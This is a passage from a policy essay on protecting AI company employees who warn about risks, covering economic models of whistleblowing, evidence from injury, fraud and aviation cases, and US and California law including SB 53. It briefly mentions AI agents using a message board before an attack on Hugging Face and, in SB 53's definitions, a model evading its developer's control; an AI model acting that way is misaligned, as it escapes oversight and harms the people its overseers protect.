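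A company may also take more care in order to keep its staff, because AI companies compete hard for researchers. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, cite Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If good researchers prefer careful employers, a company that gets a reputation for recklessness could lose people who are hard to replace. That pressure fails if researchers care more about pay or about working on the best models. Departures can even make a company less careful, because the people who care most about safety are likely to leave first. The company may replace them with people who care less and are less likely to object to its next shortcut.

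Better information for the board could make a company safer even if L were zero. Directors and senior managers sometimes take a risk because nobody has told them about it. An employee who had told OpenAI's incident-response leaders about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face would have been correcting a mistake without threatening anyone. But telling leaders about a risk changes nothing if they already know about it and have decided to go ahead, as seems to have happened when two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring. Informing the board also does little if it cannot overrule the chief executive.

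### Why managers might listen inside

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave, but if leaving is too easy, the members who care most about quality leave first and the organisation stops hearing their complaints. Loyalty can keep critics in the organisation long enough to be heard.

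A right to warn would also let employees stay and take their complaint outside the company. This would give them bargaining power similar to that of Hirschman's exit, because a manager has more reason to listen to a complaint if ignoring it could harm the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) makes a similar argument about corporate crime. It argues that many employees report internally first because the harm may grow with time and they assume the compliance department will act, and that the threat of their going to an enforcement agency if it doesn't is an effective deterrent.

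In the invented example, before anyone has complained, the managers think each employee has a 3% chance of speaking outside the company. When one employee complains internally, they raise their estimate for her to 40%. Their expected loss from her alone is now 40% of $100 million, or $40 million, which is more than the $30 million they gain by ignoring her. They fix the problem, and the public never hears of it. If this happens often, a count of public warnings will leave out most of the right's benefit.

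Whistleblowers often seem to complain inside their organisation first and outside it later. In the thirty well-known cases that Beri and Baker studied, half the whistleblowers made their first report to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last to someone outside. Cases in which managers listened at once would rarely become famous, so these figures cannot show how often internal reporting works.

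The law can add to the incentive. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a US Justice Department programme from 2024 that covers companies that receive an internal complaint. Such a company can qualify for a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it if it reports itself as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days, even if the whistleblower went to the department first. This gives managers a reason to take an internal complaint seriously and act on it quickly, but only if it concerns a crime.

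This argument assumes that fixing the problem is the cheapest way to deal with the employee who complains. If dismissing her or threatening her equity costs less than the precaution, an internal complaint only helps the company identify whom to silence. The company may also pay her to keep quiet, as in a model by Friebel and Guriev, described by De Mot and Mungan, in which top managers who inflate a firm's earnings bribe a junior manager. Or it may set up a channel that placates critics without changing anything. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that good channels could be a "useful pressure valve" for AI companies, but they improve safety only if someone also fixes the problems that employees report.

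### How a company may protect itself instead

A company facing a higher q can take the precaution, but it can also lower n, q or L by other means, some of which leave it less safe than before.

A company can respond to freer speech by letting fewer people know about a risk. In the table, cutting the number who know (n) from twenty to five reduces the expected loss from $46 million to $14 million. The company then gains about $16 million on average by skipping the precaution, so it would rationally accept almost that much in lost productivity to keep the other fifteen people uninformed. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager who finds a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it. With moderate rewards for reporting, the manager tells the worker,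 who usually fixes the defect. If the rewards are too large, the manager expects a report and says nothing, so the defect remains and whistleblowing falls because the worker has nothing to report. Zheng's example is Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder controlled information so tightly that staff struggled to see how faulty its devices were.

Limiting information to a few employees at an AI company would make it even harder for staff to piece together scattered warning signs. It is also hard for outsiders to object to, because AI companies have a legitimate reason to restrict information: a thief who steals a model can misuse it. Rules meant to keep out spies may also keep out potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues likewise observe that a government cheating on a treaty could involve only a small, well-vetted group, possibly for security reasons.

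Another response is to write less down. Nan, in *Whistleblowing and Information System Design*, models a manager who chooses how good an internal early-warning system to build. A manager who wants to maximise the firm's value picks a perfectly informative system if nobody can blow the whistle, but may prefer a less informative one if whistleblowing is plausible. Liability creates a similar incentive. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that a review which reveals that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately may help to establish negligence in later proceedings, so a company's lawyers may prefer that some concerns go unrecorded. An AI company could end up keeping less detailed logs of what its models did in testing, which would make it less likely to notice when one of them misbehaves.

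Managers can also tell staff things that are not quite true. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) models a manager who can divert company money to himself and whose pay rises with the share price. His employee can leak what he tells her. Stronger incentives to leak make investors rely more on leaks. The manager then diverts less money, because the market is more likely to notice. But he also gives the employee a rosier account, because he expects investors to see it, and she makes worse decisions as a result. If the firm depends heavily on staff having accurate information, the harm from these decisions can outweigh the benefit of less diversion once the incentives are large enough. In the model, requiring more informative public disclosures does not have this drawback, because investors then rely less on leaks. For AI companies this would favour mandatory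 reporting of safety tests, though someone would still have to know whether the reports were honest.

Finally, a company can hire people who are unlikely to talk. In De Mot and Mungan's model, a firm that intends to break the law hires a worker only if the profit he adds is at least as large as the punishment he is expected to bring on it, so larger rewards for whistleblowers lead it to turn away some productive people. The firm in the model cannot tell which applicants are likely to report, but a real one might guess from their past, and De Mot and Mungan note that former whistleblowers have trouble finding work. An AI company would probably still hire star researchers, because they are worth far more to it than the risk they bring. It would be most likely to turn away people whose work adds little to revenue, and these may well include safety staff.

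These papers show that a profit-seeking manager would sometimes want to respond in these ways, not that companies actually do. De Mot and Mungan admit that direct evidence on hiring is hard to find, since managers have good reason to hide the practice. The countermeasures also hurt the company, because engineers who are kept ignorant will build worse products and hiring for discretion means passing up talent. In the invented example, a law that raised q from 3% to 7% would restore the precaution even if only five people knew.

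### Rewards, protections and false reports

The signatories asked for protection, not money, but many economic models of whistleblowing are about rewards. In De Mot and Mungan's model, a worker reports if the reward exceeds his personal cost of reporting, so taking a dollar off the cost affects his decision as much as adding a dollar to the reward. Protections strong enough to raise q a great deal could therefore provoke the same countermeasures as large rewards. Protection and rewards differ more when the report is false, because a reward pays a liar whose story succeeds, whereas protection only spares him punishment.

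Givati (2016), in *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, models what whistleblowers personally lose by reporting and the risk of false reports. He finds that rewarding whistleblowers is better than employing more investigators when the risk of a false report is small. His abstract describes the relationship between the whistleblower's loss and the best reward as nonmonotonic, meaning that it changes direction somewhere. A plausible reason is that compensating people for a small loss is worthwhile, but beyond some point the necessary reward attracts too many false claims. Beri and Baker, who recommend generous rewards for AI, instead cite Givati as finding that the best reward increases with the whistleblower's loss.

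False reports weaken deterrence because a company gains less from behaving well if it may be blamed anyway. In the small model, let f be the probability that the company takes the precaution but still suffers the loss L because people believed a false accusation. Taking the precaution then saves the company (P − f) × L instead of P × L. In the example with twenty staff and a q of 3%, P is 46%. If f is 20%, the precaution saves $26 million and costs $30 million, so the company skips it. As Beri and Baker point out, deterrence depends on how often false reports succeed, not how many people make them. A regulator can receive thousands of worthless tips without weakening deterrence, as long as it acts on very few.

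Givati (2018), in *Of snitches and riches*, finds that when false reports are more likely to succeed, the reward may need to be larger rather than smaller, presumably because more true reports are needed to restore the gap between P and f. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, extend the model with penalties for lying. They argue that where retaliation is severe, a programme needs larger rewards, tougher sanctions against fraudulent reports, and courts accurate enough to tell which reports are fraudulent. They note that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several US programmes. This is reassuring about financial fraud, where investigators can check accounts, but less so about AI risk, where experts may disagree about whether a danger exists and an employee can be sincere but wrong.

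Even honest tips can make one another harder to notice. Casey and Niblett warn in *Noise Reduction* that good information can get lost among low-quality reports. They compare an agency that sorts tips itself with a system in which whistleblowers bring their cases to court. Beri and Baker report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. An AI office would need staff who could recognise the few reports that mattered.

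The best policy for responding to whistleblowers also depends on why they report, according to *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009). The paper compares several psychological theories of whistleblowing. De Mot and Mungan summarise the motives as wanting to do the most good for society, wanting to hurt the employer and wanting a clear conscience. Heyes and Kapur conclude that the best policy does not generally involve maximum penalties or following up every complaint, even if following up costs nothing. One reason is that employees who want to hurt their employer find complaining more attractive when it is sure to do more damage, but an employee who only wants a clear conscience may report whatever happens next.

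*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) gives a different argument against following up every tip. In its model, a wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against a potential whistleblower if the authorities intervene. If the authorities intervene whenever she reports and never otherwise, the wrongdoer can infer from an intervention that she reported. Because reporting would expose her to retaliation, she stays silent, and the authorities may receive no tips.

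A regulator can reduce this problem by making its inspections less revealing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone has sent in a tip about 10% of companies. If the regulator inspects only those, every inspected company knows that it has an informer. If it also inspects a fifth of the remaining companies at random, only about 36% of inspected companies have one. This is a reason to prefer private reports to a regulator that carries out routine inspections over warnings in a newspaper, which show everyone at the company that somebody talked.

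Laboratory experiments support part of this theory. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) found that financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to blow the whistle and did not substantially displace their concern for what others would think of them. The results on protection are less favorable to the signatories' case. De Mot and Mungan describe work by Mechtenberg and colleagues (2020), who predicted that less productive employees would be more likely to report and might do so even when the employer had done nothing wrong, presumably because whistleblower status would make them harder to dismiss. In their experiment, protection increased whistleblowing but did not produce the expected gains in detection and deterrence, possibly because the participants who played prosecutors took reports less seriously once they knew the whistleblowers were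 protected.

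## What does the evidence from other industries show?

Economists have tested the deterrence argument on real companies, mostly American ones and mostly in cases of fraud. The main difficulty is that a company that hides its misconduct well looks the same in the data as one with nothing to hide. If complaints rise after a change in the law, staff may be speaking more freely or may have more to complain about. Workplace injuries are easier to measure, because a death or a serious accident is hard to conceal. They are also closer than fraud to the physical harm that worried the signatories of the right-to-warn letter.

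### Injuries at work

By default, an American employer can dismiss a worker for any reason, a rule known as at-will employment. From the 1970s, many state courts adopted a "public policy exception", which came to forbid employers from firing workers for claiming compensation after an injury or for blowing the whistle. One state had the exception in 1970, 15 had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) compares changes in injury rates between states that adopted the exception and states that had not yet done so. In a 2022 draft, Johnson and colleagues estimated that the exception reduced injury rates by 11 to 13%. The reduction appeared in the year after adoption and lasted for several years.

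They also estimated how much of the national decline in deaths the exception explains. Between 1980 and 1994, the share of American workers in states with the exception rose from 39% to 84%, a gain of 45 percentage points. If the exception cuts fatal injuries by 12.4% wherever it applies, it should have cut the national rate by about 0.45 × 12.4%, or 5.6%. The national rate fell by 41%, so the exception accounts for roughly 14% of the fall.

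Employers seem to have made work safer rather than hidden injuries. Workplace deaths fell by about as much as serious accidents did, while the exception had no visible effect on fatal injuries outside work. The combined gravity of the violations inspectors found on routine visits was also 13.5% lower. This last result is less reliable because it shrinks in simpler versions of the analysis and in those that include the construction industry.

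The study has a large weakness as evidence for a right to warn, because the exception protected compensation claims as well as whistleblowing. Most employers pay higher insurance premiums when injured workers claim compensation, so they might have spent more on safety even if nobody had reported a hazard. Some states passed statutes that specifically protected whistleblowers, which allows a cleaner test. These statutes seem to have reduced injuries too, but the estimates were smaller and varied with the method. Statutes worked better if they let workers sue for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the employer. The federal workplace safety act, by contrast, bans retaliation but doesn't fine employers for it, so a company can afford to ignore the ban and its staff have little reason to rely on it.

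Workplaces seem to become more dangerous when workers are more afraid to speak. Under Secure Communities, a US immigration enforcement programme, local police shared the fingerprints of people they arrested with the immigration authorities. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson (2021) found that when counties took part, workplaces with Hispanic workers had more injuries but produced substantially fewer complaints to safety regulators. They think that employers cut back on safety because workers had become less willing to complain. The number of complaints alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of safety.

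Workers can also become more willing to speak up when losing their jobs would cost them less, even if the law on retaliation stays the same. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits. After the increases, workers sent regulators more safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. The comparison is imperfect because states may raise benefits when their economies are changing in other ways, but it isolates the cost of retaliation better than most.

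### Fraud and the fear of exposure

Some studies of fraud test whether managers behave better because they expect someone to report them. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform of 2010, offers whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects. The offer applied to all listed companies at almost the same time, which left no obvious group for comparison. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud*, used existing state laws to form one. Some states already paid people who reported fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested, so Dodd-Frank should have changed little for those companies and more for the rest.

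Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* reports that after Dodd-Frank took effect, "F-scores" fell by up to 22% at companies that had not already faced state whistleblower laws. An F-score estimates the risk of fraud from a company's published accounts. In an earlier dissertation, Lee found that exposure to the state laws had reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Berger and Lee suggest that worried managers tighten internal controls to find and correct fraud before a whistleblower reports it.

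An F-score measures how suspicious the accounts look, so a company that got better at disguising fraud might also improve its score. Companies that attract state pension funds may differ from the others in ways that mattered after the financial crisis. Dodd-Frank also combined rewards with protection from retaliation, so the result does not show what protection alone would have done. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes a second study, by Wiedman and Zhu, with similar findings.

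In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde found that after facing whistleblowing allegations, companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than comparable companies did. The change lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, he explains that managers learn from a complaint that regulators may now look at them more closely.

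POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* describes a sample of 317 listed companies whose employees complained to the government of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. The sample therefore leaves out companies that listened to their whistleblowers, and those that punished whistleblowers who never complained to the government. Misreporting may well have declined anyway, since employees are most likely to object when it is at its worst. Comparison with control firms helps with this problem only if those firms were misreporting as badly to begin with.

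Investors also react. *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* reports that a company's shares fell by an average of 2.8%, relative to the market, in the five days around a public allegation of financial misdeeds. For allegations of earnings manipulation, the fall was 7.3%. At a company worth $10 billion, 2.8% is $280 million. These figures give a rough idea of L, the cost of exposure in the deterrence model, but part of the fall presumably reflects expected fines and lawsuits, which might not follow if the risk exposed were lawful.

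The best evidence that one whistleblower can change behaviour at other companies comes from offshore banking. Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician, took customer files from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein and sold some to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The public learned of this on 14 February 2008, when police raided the premises of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2021) traces what happened next across tax havens.

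In the first quarter of 2008, deposits that foreign households and firms held in tax havens fell by more than 10% relative to deposits in other banking centres. Deposits between banks, which play no part in tax evasion, showed no such relative fall. Share prices also fell at Swiss banks that later admitted helping Americans evade tax or came under US investigation for it. In a 2017 working paper, Johannesen and Stolper estimated the average loss at 2.2% over four days, after allowing for wider market movements. Swiss banks with no known link to evasion had no unusual losses. The US cases against Swiss banks began six months later, so they cannot easily explain the timing.

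Later leaks had a much smaller effect. Johannesen and Stolper examined twelve of them, including the Panama Papers, the files leaked from a law firm that set up offshore companies. Deposits in havens fell by about 2.5 points on their index in quarters with a later leak, compared with 12 points for the first. Internet searches suggest that the public paid about as much attention to the later leaks as to the first. A likely reason for the smaller effect is that bankers and their customers had barely considered the possibility of a leak before 2008 but expected one afterwards.

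The same could happen at AI companies, where the first employees to speak may change what managers expect and later ones mostly confirm it. But bank customers feared prosecution, and a leak could name them. Money that left the havens may also have gone somewhere else to avoid tax, since deposits were only about a quarter of the wealth people kept there.

### Reports that stay inside the company

All these studies concern information that reaches outsiders, but companies generally say they would prefer to hear it first. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained nearly two million internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

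*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. When two companies were one standard deviation apart (a typical gap) in how heavily they used their internal reporting systems, the heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators, so the hotlines do not seem to have encouraged staff to take their complaints outside the company.

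These are correlations, and good management could explain them. The companies that used their reporting systems most were also more profitable, and companies with weaker governance used them less. A board that welcomes complaints probably also avoids lawsuits in other ways. Even so, it is hard to treat frequent hotline reports as a bad sign given the study's results.

### Why people speak, and what it costs them

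Employees often find fraud that regulators and auditors miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the detected cases, a larger share than either the SEC or the auditors. In health care, where the government is a major customer and pays people who expose fraud against it, the share was 41%, compared with 14% elsewhere. The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

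In a survey of American retail and food workers, Weil, Costa and Schneider found that 38% had experienced labour law violations. Of these, only 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% complained to a state or federal agency. The 1.4% is close to the 1% assumed for frightened staff in the deterrence model, although AI engineers have very different jobs. Unionised workers were eight times as likely to complain to the government. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, add two reasons for silence besides fear of retaliation: employees often do not know that a reporting programme exists, and they doubt that the regulator will investigate.

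The most detailed study of what happens to people who do report uses the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and keep 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined more than 5,000 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. When appeals court decisions increased the likely payment in some parts of the country, lawsuits there rose by 6.9% relative to other districts. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and slightly more cases ended in a settlement. If the larger payments had mainly attracted worthless claims, one would expect shorter investigations and fewer settlements.

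Dey and colleagues found that the share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall when the rewards for going to the government rose. They found no sign that an outside route tempts staff to bypass managers, which companies often fear.

Employees who sued said their companies usually ignored the problem they reported and opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. More than a third said the company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. In the smaller sample of Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 14 of the 17 employee whistleblowers lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These figures probably overstate how badly companies treat the average complaint, because an employee whose manager fixed the problem had no reason to sue.

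In *How Costly is Whistleblowing*, Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers earned 7.3 to 8.6% less per year, or $5,500 to $6,500, than colleagues of similar age and position, a smaller long-term loss than one might expect. They inferred each person's income from the neighbourhood median, a crude method because someone can lose a good salary without moving house. The loss fell mostly on ordinary employees, while middle and senior managers did not appear to suffer much. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. The sums can be much larger for AI employees. Kokotajlo estimated that his equity at OpenAI was worth $1.7 million, about twelve times that reward.

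Contracts can also silence workers who face no other threat. California, Illinois and New Jersey barred employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide certain unlawful conduct, such as harassment. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied workers' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. After the laws passed, reviews became more negative in industries where such agreements are common, relative to industries where they are rare. Workers had apparently been holding back true complaints even though they could post anonymously. Public campaigns against harassment at the time might also have contributed, if they affected some industries more than others.

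This is the closest existing test of what the signatories asked for, because the laws changed only what a contract could forbid. It shows that information flowed more freely, but not that employers then behaved better. Evidence for that has to come from the injury and fraud studies.

### When the warning is about danger

Most of this research concerns warnings about lawbreaking. Aviation has the best-known system for warnings that need not involve a broken law. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

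The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report hazards and mistakes, often their own. Reports go to NASA, which cannot punish the people who file them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes the names and alerts people who can fix the problem. The FAA also waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not if they committed a crime or caused an accident.

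People now submit around 100,000 reports a year to aviation's safety reporting system. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and no comparable country lacks such a system, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed. The system works partly because it seldom threatens anyone. When a pilot reports a confusing runway sign, her airline wants it fixed too, and she isn't accusing the airline of putting profit before lives. But an AI employee who reports that managers cut short a safety test is asking them to give up something they want.

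US nuclear regulation deals with that conflict more directly. Since 1978 federal law has protected nuclear workers from retaliation when they raise safety concerns. Still, when George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, complained in the early 1990s that the operator was moving too much hot fuel into a storage pool at once, his complaint had no effect for a long time, and he said the company punished him for it. In 1996, while the plant's reactors were shut down, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner to hire an independent body to oversee how it treated employees' safety concerns before it could restart the reactors.

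An idle reactor loses money every day, so the owner had a strong reason to comply. The regulator could impose that loss because the plant needed its permission to run. Millstone is only one case, but it fits what Johnson and colleagues found about statutes. The law had formally protected workers for nearly two decades, but the company changed when ignoring those workers became expensive.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when managers overrule clear warnings from staff. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C). NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering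 to put on his "management hat". The company then reversed its advice over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol, the booster contractor, had first advised against it. A channel that reached those officials directly might have stopped the launch. A right to speak to the press would have done little that night, but Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months earlier that the booster's joint could fail and kill people. If he had made that warning public, outside experts could have examined the problem before the launch.

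It is less clear that fear of exposure would have made NASA's managers more careful. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights that returned safely, and NASA had gradually come to treat such damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers were not knowingly gambling with lives. The engineers' evidence about temperature was incomplete, and that evening they could not prove that the launch would be unsafe. A manager who believes a risk is acceptable does not expect a scandal, so the threat of one cannot deter him. Someone else needs the authority to demand proof that the launch is safe.

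### What carries over to AI companies

The sizes of the fraud effects almost certainly do not carry over to AI companies. An executive who inflates earnings knows what the law forbids and roughly what the SEC may do about it, but nobody can tell an AI executive in advance which lawful decision will later seem reckless or what the consequences will be. If a 22% fall in fraud risk depended on large fines, an active regulator and investors who sell immediately, a right to warn at a private company might achieve much less.

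The injury studies are a better guide, because workers can complain about a hazard to the federal safety regulator without first proving a violation, and because the studies measured physical harm. But factory owners see injuries often enough to learn what causes them, and pay for many of them through insurance premiums, while AI companies have no such record for the disasters that worry their staff most. Factory workers are also warning about dangers to themselves. An AI engineer who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon is mostly trying to protect strangers, and may be less willing to lose a career over it.

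The evidence on willingness to speak carries over best to AI companies. A worker who fears for her income faces the same choice whether her employer is committing fraud or taking a lawful risk. Across industries and research methods, benefits, rewards and narrower contracts all changed how much workers disclosed. AI companies may need stronger measures to get the same response, since their staff have more money at stake and few belong to unions. The extra warnings would also be harder to judge than a complaint that a machine lacks a guard.

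None of these studies measures all the drawbacks of employees speaking out, and Dey and colleagues say they did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits. A complaint about an unguarded machine reveals nothing that a competitor could use, and a false one wastes a few hours of an inspector's time. A warning about an AI model could do more harm, because it might disclose how the company trained the model or, if false, delay a useful product for months.

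## Which warnings does the law protect, and what would pending bills add?

Most American employment is at will, so an employee who raises a concern needs a statute that makes retaliation unlawful. Each statute protects only certain reports, called protected disclosures. The worker must report a kind of problem the statute covers, to a recipient it lists, with adequate grounds for believing it. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) found in June 2025 that AI staff had no dedicated protection and relied on patchy state laws. Since then, California has passed a law protecting some of them, and the EU has extended its whistleblower rules to cover its AI Act. A federal bill has been pending in Congress since May 2025.

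### Laws that protect reports of lawbreaking

California law matters most because several frontier AI companies have their headquarters there. The state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a law or regulation, whether to a government agency, her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. She is protected even if she is mistaken, but she must have some law in mind. LawAI points out that a company can also neutralise such a statute with a broad non-disclosure agreement, unless the statute makes those agreements unenforceable.

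US securities law has a stronger rule about contracts. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. It applies to private companies as well as public ones, and a company can break it by putting an overbroad clause in a contract, even if the clause never silences anybody. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

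Whistleblowers invoked these rules against OpenAI in a 2024 letter to the SEC's chair. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required workers to get approval before making federal disclosures, and made them give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI says it has corrected the agreements.

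Even a perfectly drafted contract would help only with securities violations. If a company falsely told investors that it monitored every test of its models, that might be fraud, and an engineer could report it to the SEC. She would probably have nothing to report if the company had told investors nothing about monitoring. The main federal ban on retaliation in this field, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covers only listed companies and their contractors, so it does little for staff at a private frontier AI company.

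### Warnings about a lawful danger

US law has long had a standard for warnings about dangers where no law has been broken, but it applies to government employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal workers who reasonably believe that they are revealing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that judges applying this phrase should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A researcher would struggle to meet the standard by citing only a belief that AI in general has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but would have a much better chance by identifying a particular test and the flaw in it.

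Federal workers can sometimes take such a warning to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was cancelling missions that required an overnight stay, soon after it had briefed marshals about a hijacking plot. The agency later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, because only the agency's regulations had forbidden the disclosure and a regulation did not count as a law for this purpose. This protection is close to the one proposed in the fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter, though MacLean spent years in litigation to get it.

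A few states have extended the standard to private employers. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect reports of illegality. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may tell a supervisor or a public body, but must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. They can skip that step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious. An AI employee in New York therefore depends more on this general law than on the RAISE Act, the state's new frontier AI law.

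Illinois is arguably a second exception. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has covered workers who believe in good faith that a practice poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The gap the letter described is therefore narrower than California law alone would suggest, but most frontier AI staff work outside the two states that are exceptions.

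### What California's SB 53 added

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also added whistleblower protections to the Labor Code for staff of "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

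These protections apply only to a "covered employee", which the statute defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and discovers a danger by accident may not qualify. Contractors are not covered.

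The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The harm need not have happened yet, but the employee must think that harm on this scale might happen. The proposed federal bill has no such minimum, and Sayidali and colleagues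 consider its standard considerably broader and better suited to the uncertainty of AI risk.

Reporting a breach of the transparency rules may often be easier. If a company promises a certain safety test in its published framework and managers skip it, an employee can report the broken promise without estimating how many people might be hurt. Because SB 53 is a state law, the general statute should protect any employee who reports a violation to the government or her manager, including staff outside the risk teams. The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters most when the danger is lawful and the company has made no relevant promise.

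SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent experts. The law is fairly strong on contracts, however. A frontier developer may not adopt or enter into an agreement that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, so it can break the law before anyone speaks, as a company can under the SEC's rule.

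Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports. They must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. This meets part of the letter's second principle, because concerns reach the board, but the process does not automatically send them to a regulator or an outside organisation.

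An employee who alleges retaliation must show that her disclosure was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Suppose a company dismisses a safety tester three weeks after her report and blames her poor work. If the timing and her manager's emails show that the report played a part, the company must meet that higher standard to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. She does not have to prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext.

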